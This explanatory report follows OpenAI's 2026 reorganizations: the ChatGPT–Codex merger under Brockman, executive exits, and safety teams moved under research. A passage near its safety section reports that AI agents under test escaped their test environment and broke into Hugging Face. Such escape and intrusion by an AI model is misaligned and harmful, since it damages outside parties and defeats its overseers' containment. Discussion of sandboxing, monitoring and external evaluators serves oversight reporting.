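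Kevin Weil left his post as chief product officer in the autumn of 2025 to start OpenAI for Science, a group that built AI tools for researchers. 智东西 attributes that move to the overlap between his job and Simo's. In January 2026 his group released Prism, a web app for scientific work. OpenAI now closed Prism as a separate product and moved the roughly 10 people behind it to Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, who was to build its features into the Codex desktop app. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* connected this to the plan for a single large app. The other members of Weil's group went to product, research and infrastructure teams, which left the science work without its own executive. A spokesperson said OpenAI was still committed to speeding up scientific discovery, and on the same day the company announced GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for life scientists.

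Weil wrote that it was his last day "as OpenAI for Science is being decentralized into other research teams". Of the three exits, his is the most directly linked to a reorganization.

Bill Peebles had led Sora. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) noted that he was leaving only weeks after OpenAI announced Sora's end. In his farewell post, he credited Sora with starting a wave of industry investment in AI video and argued that such research needs protection from a company's main product priorities. He also warned that a lab that works only on what seems most important will not do well in the long run. Tworek had said something similar in January about research at OpenAI. But Peebles had received enough computing power to build a product that millions of people downloaded, and he lost that computing power after most of them stopped using the product.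 His case is therefore weaker evidence than Tworek's that OpenAI would not fund unusual ideas.

Srinivas Narayanan, chief technology officer for business applications, also left, but OpenAI did not close his side of the company, which Simo wanted to strengthen. His work included the engineering behind OpenAI's API. He told colleagues that he was leaving to spend time with his family, and WIRED treated his exit and Peebles's as unrelated to Weil's. 智东西 reported that he had worked under Lightcap. If so, he had lost his boss two weeks earlier, but he did not publicly connect the two events.

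## May: ChatGPT, Codex and the developer platform are merged under Greg Brockman

On Friday 15 May, six weeks into Simo's leave, Brockman told staff that his temporary control of OpenAI's products was now permanent. ChatGPT, Codex and the API for outside developers would merge into one product organization. WIRED first reported the change, according to The Key Executives.

OpenAI wanted to build the merged products around agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and use other software to do so. Brockman wrote that the company would "merge ChatGPT and Codex into one unified agentic experience for all", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*. The main product was to be the desktop superapp planned since March.

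OpenAI told TechCrunch that Simo had worked with Brockman on the changes and that it expected her back, but gave no date. Her involvement is plausible given reporting from March, when she told staff that OpenAI was spreading its efforts "across too many apps and stacks" (a stack is the set of software underneath an application). The Keyword also cited the Wall Street Journal as saying that Brockman would "oversee the product revamp and related organization changes", so he was already due to reorganize the product teams before Simo went on leave.

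However, in March Brockman was supporting a project that Simo led, and in May he took over the product half of her job with no end date. If she had returned, her job would have been smaller or would have overlapped with his. Instead, she gave up the full-time job in July and Brockman kept the products, as PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) reported.

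### The new assignments

Brockman divided the product organization into four areas. The Next Web named the heads of two, and Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts Greg Brockman in Charge of Product* named the other two.

| Area | Leader from 15 May | Before |
|---|---|---|
| All products | Greg Brockman | Simo, with Brockman standing in from April |
| Core products and platform | Thibault Sottiaux | Sottiaux for Codex; Nick Turley for ChatGPT; Srinivas Narayanan for API engineering, until April |
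| Enterprise products and critical industries | Nick Turley | Narayanan for the engineering of business applications, until April |
| Consumer products | Ashley Alexander | Turley, as head of ChatGPT |
| Infrastructure, advertising, data science and growth | Vijaye Raji | Teams in Simo's division |

Raji's infrastructure was probably the software systems that the products share, since Brockman kept the data centers.

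Sottiaux gained the most of the four. A month earlier, he ran Codex and took in the small team behind Prism, the app for scientists. He now ran the core of every major product for consumers, businesses and developers, which overlapped with both Turley's and Alexander's areas. For example, a decision about how ChatGPT should work inside a bank might concern Sottiaux and Turley equally, and only Brockman was in charge of both.

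Turley's move is harder to judge. He gave up ChatGPT, the product that made OpenAI famous, after overseeing its growth to more than 900 million weekly users. But he moved to the business customers OpenAI most wanted to win. Fortune (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, put them at roughly 40% of revenue in June and said the share could reach 50% by the end of the year.

By October there was little doubt that Sottiaux ran ChatGPT. nextbigwhat's *OpenAI’s head of ChatGPT says most Internet actions will soon be taken* (2026) called him the head of ChatGPT and described him as leading both ChatGPT and Codex. The headline of 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), which uses Sottiaux's nickname, says that Codex had absorbed ChatGPT within a year of his taking over Codex.

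### Why OpenAI merged the products

Brockman told staff that OpenAI was consolidating "to execute with maximum focus toward the agentic future" and to win with both consumers and businesses, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI consolidates product teams around all-in-one AI experiences*. A chip shortage was part of the reason. On a podcast that spring, Brockman said OpenAI's computing power was "not enough for even a personal assistant and the Codex line".

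The products were also becoming more alike. A chatbot that can edit files and use websites needs much of the same technology as a coding agent, so separate teams would build it twice. The Next Web argued that the old structure had made ChatGPT, Codex and the API compete for chips, engineers and the leadership's attention.

OpenAI had reason to hurry because it faced competition for both programmers and chatbot users. Its rivals for programmers included Anthropic and Cursor, a coding tool that had reached $2 billion in annualized revenue. ChatGPT's share of visits to AI sites had fallen from 86.7% to 64.5% in a year, while the share of Google's Gemini had risen from 5.7% to 21.5%, according to figures from the web traffic firm SimilarWeb cited by The Next Web. The market was growing fast, so ChatGPT's smaller share does not mean that fewer people were using it.

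The Next Web also argued that one platform would be easier to explain to investors than a collection of apps, which mattered for a company preparing an IPO. OpenAI later made a similar argument in a statement on its strategy, writing that one investment in model research supports many products and that people who know ChatGPT from home bring that familiarity to work. If so, splitting consumer and business products between separate organizations would waste an advantage that Anthropic lacked because its consumer audience was smaller.

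### Doubts about another reshuffle

The Verge called the change "yet another reorganization" in the opening of its report, which AI Nexus Daily's *OpenAI keeps shuffling its executives in bid to win AI agent battle* (2026) reproduces. The Verge also noted that some of April's arrangements were still in place. For example, Kwon, Friar and Dresser were still covering the business side of Simo's job.

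ChatGPT staff had started reporting to a temporary boss only in April, and now their product head was moving to another area too. But the May change removed one source of uncertainty, since product teams no longer had a temporary boss. It also followed a plan the leadership had described in March.

The Next Web had two other doubts. It noted that OpenAI had upstaged Google's 2024 developer conference by unveiling a new model, GPT-4o, the day before. This time, with the conference again days away, OpenAI had announced only a reorganization. The outlet also questioned whether one person could run both products and infrastructure at a company of this size, particularly while Brockman was a central figure in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who wanted to undo its conversion from a nonprofit. EMARKETER reported on 19 May that the lawsuit had been dismissed, but Brockman's workload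 remained a reasonable concern.

### The combined app

OpenAI released the combined desktop application on 9 July, just under eight weeks after the memo. Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* called it the company's "long-awaited super app". Engadget also traced the project to March and preparatory work to April, so the May reorganization does not fully explain the quick release.

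The new app kept the chatbot and the coding agent, in sections called Chat and Codex, and added a section called Work. ChatGPT Work was an agent for office tasks that could collect information from a company's email, files and messaging apps and turn it into a spreadsheet, presentation or website. It could keep working for hours or repeat a task on a schedule. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), more than a million of Codex's 5 million weekly users were already using it for work other than software development; ChatGPT Work was designed for that kind of use.

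OpenAI built the new ChatGPT desktop app on Codex. According to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*, updating an existing Codex app turned it into the ChatGPT app, which still opened in the Codex section. OpenAI renamed the old ChatGPT desktop program ChatGPT Classic.

Some Mac users disliked the change. *ChatGPT Work and ChatGPT Classic* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the developer Steve Troughton-Smith, who mocked OpenAI for replacing an app built specifically for the Mac with one built on Electron, a tool for making desktop programs with web technology. Federico Viticci, who writes about Apple software, thought OpenAI had "kinda fumbled it" and that Anthropic had done slightly better with its own combination of chat, office work and coding. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch* also described the merger of Codex into the desktop app as confusing.

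The parts were not fully integrated at first. On the web and on phones, Work ran on OpenAI's servers, but the desktop version could also use files on the user's computer. At launch, conversations from the web did not appear in the desktop app. Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation and wrote that the company was trying "unsuccessfully" to clarify the product.

OpenAI discontinued Atlas, the third program in the March plan, as a separate product. It had launched the browser only in October 2025. The new app got a built-in browser, and Atlas was due to stop working on 9 August, a month after the announcement. Users had to export their bookmarks themselves, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) described this as more of a reshuffle than a retreat from browsing, since much of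 what Atlas did moved into ChatGPT. But in an August interview, Altman listed Atlas with Sora among the good products OpenAI had given up to save computing power and staff for more important work, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026).

### What followed by December

Use of the agents grew quickly. Sottiaux said in an interview that summer that Codex had about 20 million users, 许 reported in *OpenAI高管预判：Codex与ChatGPT终将“消失”*. By October, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had more than 40 million weekly users, according to 机器之心. The figures are not directly comparable because the second includes ChatGPT Work, but the growth is still large. Putting both agents in the main ChatGPT app, where even people on the free plan could use them, probably helped.

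Most ChatGPT users had not switched to agents, however. Forty million is about a thirtieth of the roughly 1.2 billion users OpenAI had by then. Altman admitted in the August interview that he had underestimated how slowly people change their habits. Even he still clicked through his email and copied and pasted text when he could have used Codex.

The merged group also worked on products beyond the desktop app. That autumn, OpenAI announced more than 20 products at DevDay, its developer conference. The most prominent was Dots, a personal agent that runs around the clock and works across a user's devices. 董 reported in *重置之神”Tibo：我们又进入了“新AI时代* that Sottiaux also led Dots and planned to build its abilities into ChatGPT eventually. Brockman had said in the spring that OpenAI lacked the chips for both a personal assistant and Codex, but within months it was offering both. Dots also gave users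 another product to learn while OpenAI was supposed to be combining its existing ones.

Sixteen partner companies let people sign in to their services with a ChatGPT account, and Sottiaux said OpenAI would share revenue with the makers of popular plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other software. Access to ChatGPT's audience and the prospect of shared revenue gave developers a reason to build for ChatGPT itself as well as pay for the API.

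In early November, OpenAI had still not finished the "one unified agentic experience" from Brockman's memo. It was planning to merge the Chat and Work tabs so that someone could ask an ordinary question and then hand over a longer task in the same conversation. The change would start with selected users, according to Mangalam (2026) in *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience*. Sottiaux said it had not yet been released.

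凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI计划合并ChatGPT聊天与工作模式，Codex仍保持独立* (2026) that Codex would remain separate even after that, although Sottiaux had said in the summer that both names should eventually disappear. Keeping it separate may make sense, because programmers need tools that would clutter the screen for everyone else. From December, OpenAI planned to count ChatGPT and Codex use against one shared limit for Plus, Pro and Business customers, with ordinary quick chats exempt. The old desktop app was also still running, and OpenAI set its closure for 30 January 2027, according to Loupia's *ChatGPT Classic va disparaître au profit de la nouvelle application d’OpenAI* (2026).

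## July and August: safety work is placed under research

On 10 July 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had reorganized its safety teams and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment. OpenAI created a new post for her, vice president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese while OpenAI looked for a permanent successor.

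Chen said the reason was that OpenAI was working faster. "We are training models at a much faster cadence," he wrote, according to WIRED reporting cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He said release cycles had become much shorter as a result, and the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". More frequent releases give safety testers less time between the end of training and the launch. Chen told WIRED that he wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

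### The reporting line before and after

OpenAI moved the head of safety further from Altman twice in 2026.

| Period | Reporting line | People between the head of safety and Altman |
|---|---|---|
| January to 24 March | Heidecke → Altman | None |
| 24 March to early July | Heidecke → Chen → Altman | One |
| From early July | Jain → Glaese → Chen → Altman | Two |

The first line comes from Altman's May 2025 plan and Heath's reporting that summer. The second line follows from Altman handing safety to Chen on 24 March, which The Information reported. Heidecke presumably reported directly to Chen.

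Safety was therefore already part of the research organization more than three months before the July memo. The memo added a post below Chen, held by Glaese, that covered both research and safety. Chen remained in charge of research as a whole. Wong describes Glaese's expanded role in *OpenAI safety head Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle, says Wired*, and *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter commentary, notes that she reported to Chen.

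In January the head of safety reported directly to the chief executive, but by mid-July a concern raised formally had to pass through two people who were also responsible for improving the models. Jain could presumably still call Altman if something alarmed her.

### Four departures

Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst. He became head of safety systems in 2024, when Lilian Weng left and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Murati. According to The Next Web, his work covered model alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities, and training methods that reward a model for following written rules. He was due to leave at the end of July.

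Reporters said he left after the reorganization, which had put a new manager between him and Chen. That change may have led him to leave, or he may have already decided to go, giving Chen a reason to rearrange the teams. Chen's public statement thanked him but did not explain the departure.

Joshua Achiam had resigned four days before Gizmodo covered Heidecke's exit. He had been chief futurist for about five months, since OpenAI broke up the mission alignment team. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July, Axios reported. In 2025 she chaired the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. OpenAI had moved all governance of its safety work to that group. It is unclear whether she still chaired it when she left.

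In August the *Financial Times* reported that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had also left. She had taken the job in August 2025 and stayed less than a year, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

Four senior people is a lot to lose in such a short time, but Heidecke is the only one whose responsibilities the July memo clearly changed. Achiam no longer ran a team, and neither he nor Bakalar is known to have had authority over model releases. Agarwal's exit may have mattered more than its brief coverage suggests, because the committee she had chaired dealt with safety decisions across the company.

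The head of safety's job had also changed hands often. AI analyst Andrew Curran compared the turnover to a curse from the Harry Potter books, according to 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. Frequent turnover causes practical problems even when each person leaves for a different reason, because a new head has to learn which earlier warnings turned out to be right and which teams tend to ask for exceptions.

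### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In mid-August the *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people responsible for areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity. Several outlets repeated the report, including The Next Web in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

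On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) added that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team and that this was the only change to it.

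Engadget apologized for its original article. The Next Web kept its original text below a correction, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first, and noted that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

In both accounts, Scandinaro has given up the leadership, the work on catastrophic risks continues, and specialists are responsible for different subjects. Nobody appears to have lost a job, although Engadget's original text referred to "staff cuts". The accounts differ on whether the specialists and their staff still form a team.

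That depends partly on what counts as a team. If the people working on biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement still plan their work together under Jain, OpenAI can reasonably say that the Preparedness team exists and that she now leads it. If each group belongs to a different team and they meet only when a launch is near, the *Financial Times* description is more accurate. OpenAI did not name the three research leaders or say how many people worked for them, which would have helped answer the question.

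"Disbanded" is probably too strong given OpenAI's direct denial, but "the only change" understates the loss of a dedicated head. Scandinaro's only job had been to think about catastrophic risks, while Jain had to oversee that work along with the rest of safety systems. Having everyone report to her therefore only partly answers The Next Web's complaint that no single team "holds the whole picture." On either account, responsibility for the work changed hands, so this was a reorganization.

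OpenAI had tried something similar in 2025, before it recruited Scandinaro to put one person in charge of the work again. He held that job for less than six months.

The company also gave two different but compatible reasons for the change, one about simplifying the organization and the other about making it safer. The Next Web and Engadget reported that OpenAI called the change streamlining ahead of the IPO. According to Calcalist, Brockman spoke of "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development" and said that advances in the technology required "more robust" safeguards.

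Critics of the change saw a pattern because OpenAI had already dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when team leader Miles Brundage resigned, and its mission alignment team in February 2026. But these teams did quite different work, some of it not technical, so the number of closures is a poor measure of how much safety testing OpenAI had given up.

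### What Scandinaro does now

Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI. According to The Next Web, he now works on the implications of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The outlet called the assignment narrower than his old one and probably harder.

The subject is close to one of the three areas that OpenAI listed in its denial. OpenAI's statement doesn't show whether Scandinaro is the research leader for AI self-improvement, in which case he would report to Jain, or works separately on longer-term questions.

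The move was not clearly a demotion. Self-improvement matters a great deal at a company that uses its own models to do research, and someone who had worked on safety at Anthropic might well prefer studying it to managing a team. But Altman had presented the appointment in February as the start of changes across the whole company. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* quotes him as saying Scandinaro "has his work cut out for him". Someone else would now have to carry out most of whatever changes the two men had planned.

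### The Hugging Face break-in and the August slowdown

Two other events that summer made the reorganization look worse. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In response, members of Congress raised questions and the head of Hugging Face called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks.

In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. The Next Web pointed out that the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's written policy on dangerous capabilities, existed for this kind of decision. OpenAI did not say who had decided to slow the work.

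No source links either event causally to the reorganization. The slowdown came a month after Chen's memo, so it cannot have prompted the move to Glaese. The *Financial Times* reported that the Preparedness team ended shortly before the slowdown. The Next Web emphasized this timing but also wrote that the sequence proved nothing. The team's staff were still at OpenAI and may well have done the tests that led to the slowdown.

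Brockman came closest to connecting the break-in with how OpenAI organizes its work. When his Stratechery interviewer said in September that OpenAI had not seemed particularly concerned about cybersecurity before the incident, Brockman replied that the company had since changed its culture and operations. He said it needed teams "working together very tightly in a loop", with much higher standards for setting policies, and that it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems. He did not mention Glaese's appointment or the Preparedness team, but his remarks fit the argument for integration that Chen had made before the incident became public.

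The slowdown is better evidence about the new arrangement than the break-in is. It shows that OpenAI could still hold back a model after safety had moved under Glaese. But it is only one case, and the danger was unusually easy to see. The model had just crossed the company's own threshold, weeks after other models attacked an outside company, which made it much easier to delay than a model whose risks are uncertain.

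### Safety staff inside or outside research

OpenAI's case for integration depends on timing. If a specialist in biological weapons first saw a model after training and found that it gave dangerous advice, OpenAI would have to add safeguards in a hurry or postpone the launch. If the specialist had worked with the researchers from the beginning, they could have noticed the problem in an earlier version and changed the training. According to 金融界, an OpenAI spokesperson argued that good safety decisions require understanding what a model can do, and that good research decisions require understanding the safety implications.

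The Next Web added that a central risk team can become a place where warnings get filed and forgotten, partly because its members are not the people who know the models best. Many companies have moved security specialists into engineering teams for this reason.

Critics argue that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product, according to The Next Web. If Jain wanted to hold back a model for another month of tests, she would first have to persuade Glaese, who is also responsible for research, and then Chen, whose organization built the model. Both might agree with her, but they would also bear much of the burden of the delay, especially while OpenAI was trying to catch up with Anthropic and preparing to sell shares.

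The concern about commercial pressure is much older than this reorganization. Fortune (2025) reports that Dario Amodei and several other researchers left OpenAI in 2020 partly because they thought it was putting commercial success ahead of safety. They went on to found Anthropic. Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Sutskever, publicly made a similar complaint when he resigned in May 2024 (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Leike now works for Anthropic, a competitor, but he made the complaint before joining it.

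However, Leike's Superalignment team was separate and reportedly never got the computing power that OpenAI had promised it, so his experience does not show that a separate team would have been better protected. Independence does little for a team if someone else controls its computing power. Since March, Chen had been responsible for safety and had also helped decide how to divide computing power among research projects. That might make it easier for safety staff to get the computing power they need, or easier for him to give it to other projects.

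When OpenAI moved its superalignment researchers into its broader research organization in 2024, Holmes wrote in The Information that the new structure seemed to concentrate more power directly under Altman. Two years later, Altman had handed safety to someone else, and critics worried instead about the power of research leaders. A safety team may face pressure wherever it sits in a company, because everyone senior enough to protect it also wants the company to succeed.

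Much of the disagreement would go away if OpenAI separated the job of finding dangers and designing safeguards from the job of deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Specialists doing the first job benefit from working beside the people who build models, but the case for independence is much stronger for release decisions. The Next Web argued that under the old structure a named team owned those decisions, so regulators, reporters and employees could hold it to account. This probably overstates the Preparedness team's power, since other people also had a say over launches. But OpenAI could answer the criticism fairly easily by saying who has the authority to stop a release and whether that person also has to meet research targets.

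David Robinson, who left OpenAI that autumn after three and a half years, had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. He doubted that rules were the main problem and wanted leading AI laboratories to work with the rigor of nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety and security practices.

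In a memo, Chen cited faster releases as a reason to bring safety and research closer together, while Robinson thought the speed itself was unsafe. If Robinson is right, moving safety staff closer to researchers will help only if the safety staff can also slow the work down.

### The arrangement in December 2026

OpenAI had not announced any reversal of the July changes by early December. As far as is publicly known, safety still reported to Glaese and, through her, to Chen. It was unclear whether Jain's appointment had become permanent. OpenAI named her interim head of safety systems in July but called her "our head of safety" in its August statement, which may have been shorthand.

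OpenAI published more about its methods in *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, the same month as a reported conflict over safety. The document sets out protections for each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI isolates models in sandboxes, which are closed test environments. It tests their alignment and monitors them closely before and during internal use, and adds safeguards against misuse after public release.

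OpenAI also arranged for outsiders to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would carry out the evaluations independently. They were to work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules covering conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This gives some independent scrutiny to work that is now part of research, although assessing a model does not by itself give the evaluators the power to stop it.

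The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board sits above the executives and oversees safety practices across OpenAI, including the business. Zico Kolter chairs it. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and has evaluated advanced AI models for the US government, would join. Neither Kolter nor Christiano is part of Chen's organization.

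## July and August: Fidji Simo, Brad Lightcap and Denise Dresser leave

Within five weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced the exits of three people who had run its business side.

| Executive | Announced | Time at OpenAI | Stated reason | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidji Simo | 9 July | Almost 11 months, the last three on leave | Recovery from a chronic illness | None; Brockman, Friar and Kwon reportedly divided her duties |
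| Brad Lightcap | 11 August | Eight years | To start something new | None announced; Dresser had taken over most of his old duties in April |
| Denise Dresser | 13 August | Eight months | To pursue other opportunities | Dali Rajic, from 24 August |

In August, Lightcap announced his exit on X on a Tuesday, and OpenAI announced Dresser's in a post dated that Thursday. Some press accounts confuse the order. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI高管接连离职引担忧* (2026) puts Dresser before Lightcap in one paragraph and after him in another.

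Reports also differ on whether Dresser stayed eight months or nine. OpenAI appointed her on 9 December 2025, according to the Associated Press's *Slack CEO leaves Salesforce to become OpenAI’s first revenue chief* (2025), so eight months had passed when it announced her exit. The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns* gives nine, probably by rounding up.

### Simo becomes a part-time adviser

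Simo wrote on X that she had gone on leave after an illness she had had for seven years worsened severely, and that she now needed to focus fully on recovering. Altman replied that he was "really sad about this", according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026). The same day, OpenAI released the combined ChatGPT app that she had championed in March.

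Nobody replaced Simo as chief executive of AGI deployment. Bloomberg reported, citing an internal memo, that Brockman, Friar and Kwon would divide her responsibilities. Reuters could not confirm this at the time, but Forlini (2026) later wrote in *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI's new chief revenue officer?* that Brockman had taken over the revenue organization in early July.

This left Dresser in a weaker position. In April she was one of three executives covering the business half of Simo's job, but she was not among those who reportedly took it over in July. She still ran sales, now under Brockman. Her two previous bosses at OpenAI, Lightcap and Simo, no longer ran any part of the business she worked in.

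*Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI* (Hinchliffe, 2026) called Simo's exit a huge loss for a company preparing to go public and a sign of how fragile women's hold on power still is. Simo, Friar and Dresser were the only women among OpenAI's nine top leaders in January, and only Friar was still in her job by the end of August.

### Lightcap leaves to start something new

Lightcap told staff on 11 August that he was leaving, and posted the news on X the same day. He gave few details of his plans, but wrote that there were "a few important new things the world will need to get right" as AI advanced. He expected to stay for a few more weeks.

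Lightcap had come to OpenAI from the startup investor Y Combinator, where he had worked with Altman, according to The Next Web's *Brad Lightcap is leaving OpenAI after eight years to start something new*. By his own account, he built the first versions of OpenAI's finance, legal, personnel, security, sales and partnership teams. Forlini considered his exit the most significant of the year for that reason. It changed less in practice than Simo's or Dresser's, because he had already given up most of those teams in April.

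Lightcap said he had begun thinking in recent months about problems that might "stand in the way" of OpenAI's goals. This is consistent with a voluntary exit, and no source has reported that anyone told him to leave. However, the *Financial Times* noted that several executives had moved into new or loosely defined jobs before they left. According to 龙's summary, it named Lightcap, Weil and Achiam. If the narrower job made Lightcap lose interest in OpenAI, the April change contributed to his exit even if nobody intended it to.

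The Next Web found the timing odd, since executives rarely leave shortly before an IPO without a reason. But OpenAI had completed a $7 billion purchase of employees' shares the day before. Two former employees told Forlini that many people had made around $10 million from the sale, including some outside the leadership. Lightcap had been at OpenAI since 2018 and probably held far more shares than most of them. If he sold shares in it, he had less reason to wait for the IPO.

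### Conflicting accounts of Dresser's exit

OpenAI announced Dresser's departure in the same post as Rajic's appointment. OpenAI (2026) credited her with building the sales team and strengthening relationships with major customers. It said Rajic would create the "revenue operating system" the company needed for its next phase. Brockman added that Dresser had "worked tirelessly to get the team to where it is today."

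Axios and others called this Brockman's blog post, though it was a company announcement that quoted him. In a separate post on 16 August, he admitted that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*.

Brockman was in charge of sales, so he must have known why Dresser was leaving. But employers rarely criticize someone in a public farewell, and he did not say whose idea her departure was. Dresser presented the decision as her own, writing on LinkedIn that she had "made the difficult decision to leave OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026). She gave no reason beyond other opportunities and did not respond to Forlini's request for comment.

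An unnamed source gave Axios a much harsher explanation, calling the recent departures, as a group, a long-overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. Axios did not say how close the source was to any of the decisions, so this person might have known how Brockman judged his executives or might only have been repeating office gossip. The description doesn't fit Simo, who was ill. A large investor told the *Financial Times* that some exits were for health reasons and others were a clear-out. According to 龙, the investor thought it normal for a company to reorganize before an IPO.

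In November, The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reported that Brockman had called Dresser in August and told her that her time at OpenAI was ending. The call was private, so the account probably came from Brockman, Dresser or someone they told. It is the only account that describes a specific event.

Brockman most likely pushed Dresser out. Her statement does not necessarily contradict The Information's version, because people who learn that their job is ending often resign and describe the decision as theirs. Rajic's recruitment also supports that version. Forlini reported that the investor Josh Kushner introduced Rajic to OpenAI and that Brockman decided to hire him. OpenAI could hardly have recruited the president of a large Google-owned company in the two weeks before the announcement, so Brockman had probably started looking for a replacement before he called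 Dresser.

TechCentral.ie's *Departure of OpenAI top executives causes unrest among investors ahead of IPO* (2026) adds that Dresser may have forfeited substantial pay by leaving within a year. That would be another reason to doubt she wanted to go, but the terms of her contract are not public.

It is unclear whether Dresser had performed badly. OpenAI missed sales targets early in the year, but Lightcap was still above her then. Annualized revenue from business customers rose 32% in July, her last full month before the announcement, compared with more than 20% for the company as a whole. Brockman gave these figures in an internal memo, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by IT之家. But people familiar with the business told the *Financial Times* that most of OpenAI's growth in 2026 had come from GPT-5.6, a model it released in July, so the increase doesn't prove that she was good at the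 job.

OpenAI had also been putting Dresser in front of customers. She was the main presenter at a recent event on AI for businesses, where she interviewed Altman on stage, and she often spoke to reporters. Axios wrote that she had helped the company catch up with its competitors. OpenAI would probably not have given her such a public role if it already planned to remove her, which suggests that the decision came after Brockman took over sales in July. He may have wanted to choose someone for the job himself.

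### The contest with Anthropic

OpenAI hired Dresser in 2025 to win business customers from Anthropic, and this was still the main task when she left. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, put Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2026 at about $65 billion, well ahead of OpenAI's. ChatGPT had more users, but Semafor's *More OpenAI executives exit* (2026) reported a perception that Anthropic led among business customers.

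Much of Anthropic's strength was in programming, and engineers who used its coding agent, Claude Code, every day needed a good reason to switch. OpenAI's strongest argument that summer was price. It charged significantly less for GPT-5.6 than Anthropic did for its most expensive model, Fable 5, as companies were starting to watch their AI bills.

Business customers were also becoming more important to OpenAI. They made up about 40% of its business in January, according to Outlook Business, but by mid-August Friar was telling investors that they already brought in more revenue than consumers did. OpenAI said more than two million businesses used its products, twice as many as a year earlier.

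Figures from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, show some improvement for OpenAI in September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales* that OpenAI's Astra model overtook Anthropic's Fable in business spending that month. But the comparison covers only those two models. In August, Ramp's data had shown Fable 5 leveling off at about 11% of customers' spending on Anthropic's tools, and the cheaper Opus 5 had passed it. OpenAI could therefore overtake Fable while Anthropic still earned more from the same customers.

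Rajic also deserves little credit for Astra's lead, since he had been at OpenAI for less than a month. Large companies often take months to agree to a purchase, so many of those customers must have been talking to OpenAI while Dresser still ran sales.

### What Rajic was hired to change

Rajic had been president and chief operating officer of Wiz, which Google bought in 2026 for $32 billion. Before that he held senior sales jobs at the software companies AppDynamics and Zscaler. Jyoti Bansal, who hired him at AppDynamics in 2012, told Forlini, "If OpenAI is behind on enterprise, he is definitely the guy." A source with ties to Anthropic called his recruitment a coup.

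Former colleagues told Forlini that Rajic treats selling mainly as a science. He follows a method called MEDDPICC, an eight-part checklist for judging whether a customer is likely to buy. Suppose a hospital chain is considering AI for its billing department. The salesperson has to find out:

- how much time or money the software would save;
- what problem slow billing causes now;
- who controls the budget;
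- who inside the chain will argue for the purchase;
- how the chain compares products;
- who has to approve the choice;
- how long the contract will take;
- which competitors are bidding.

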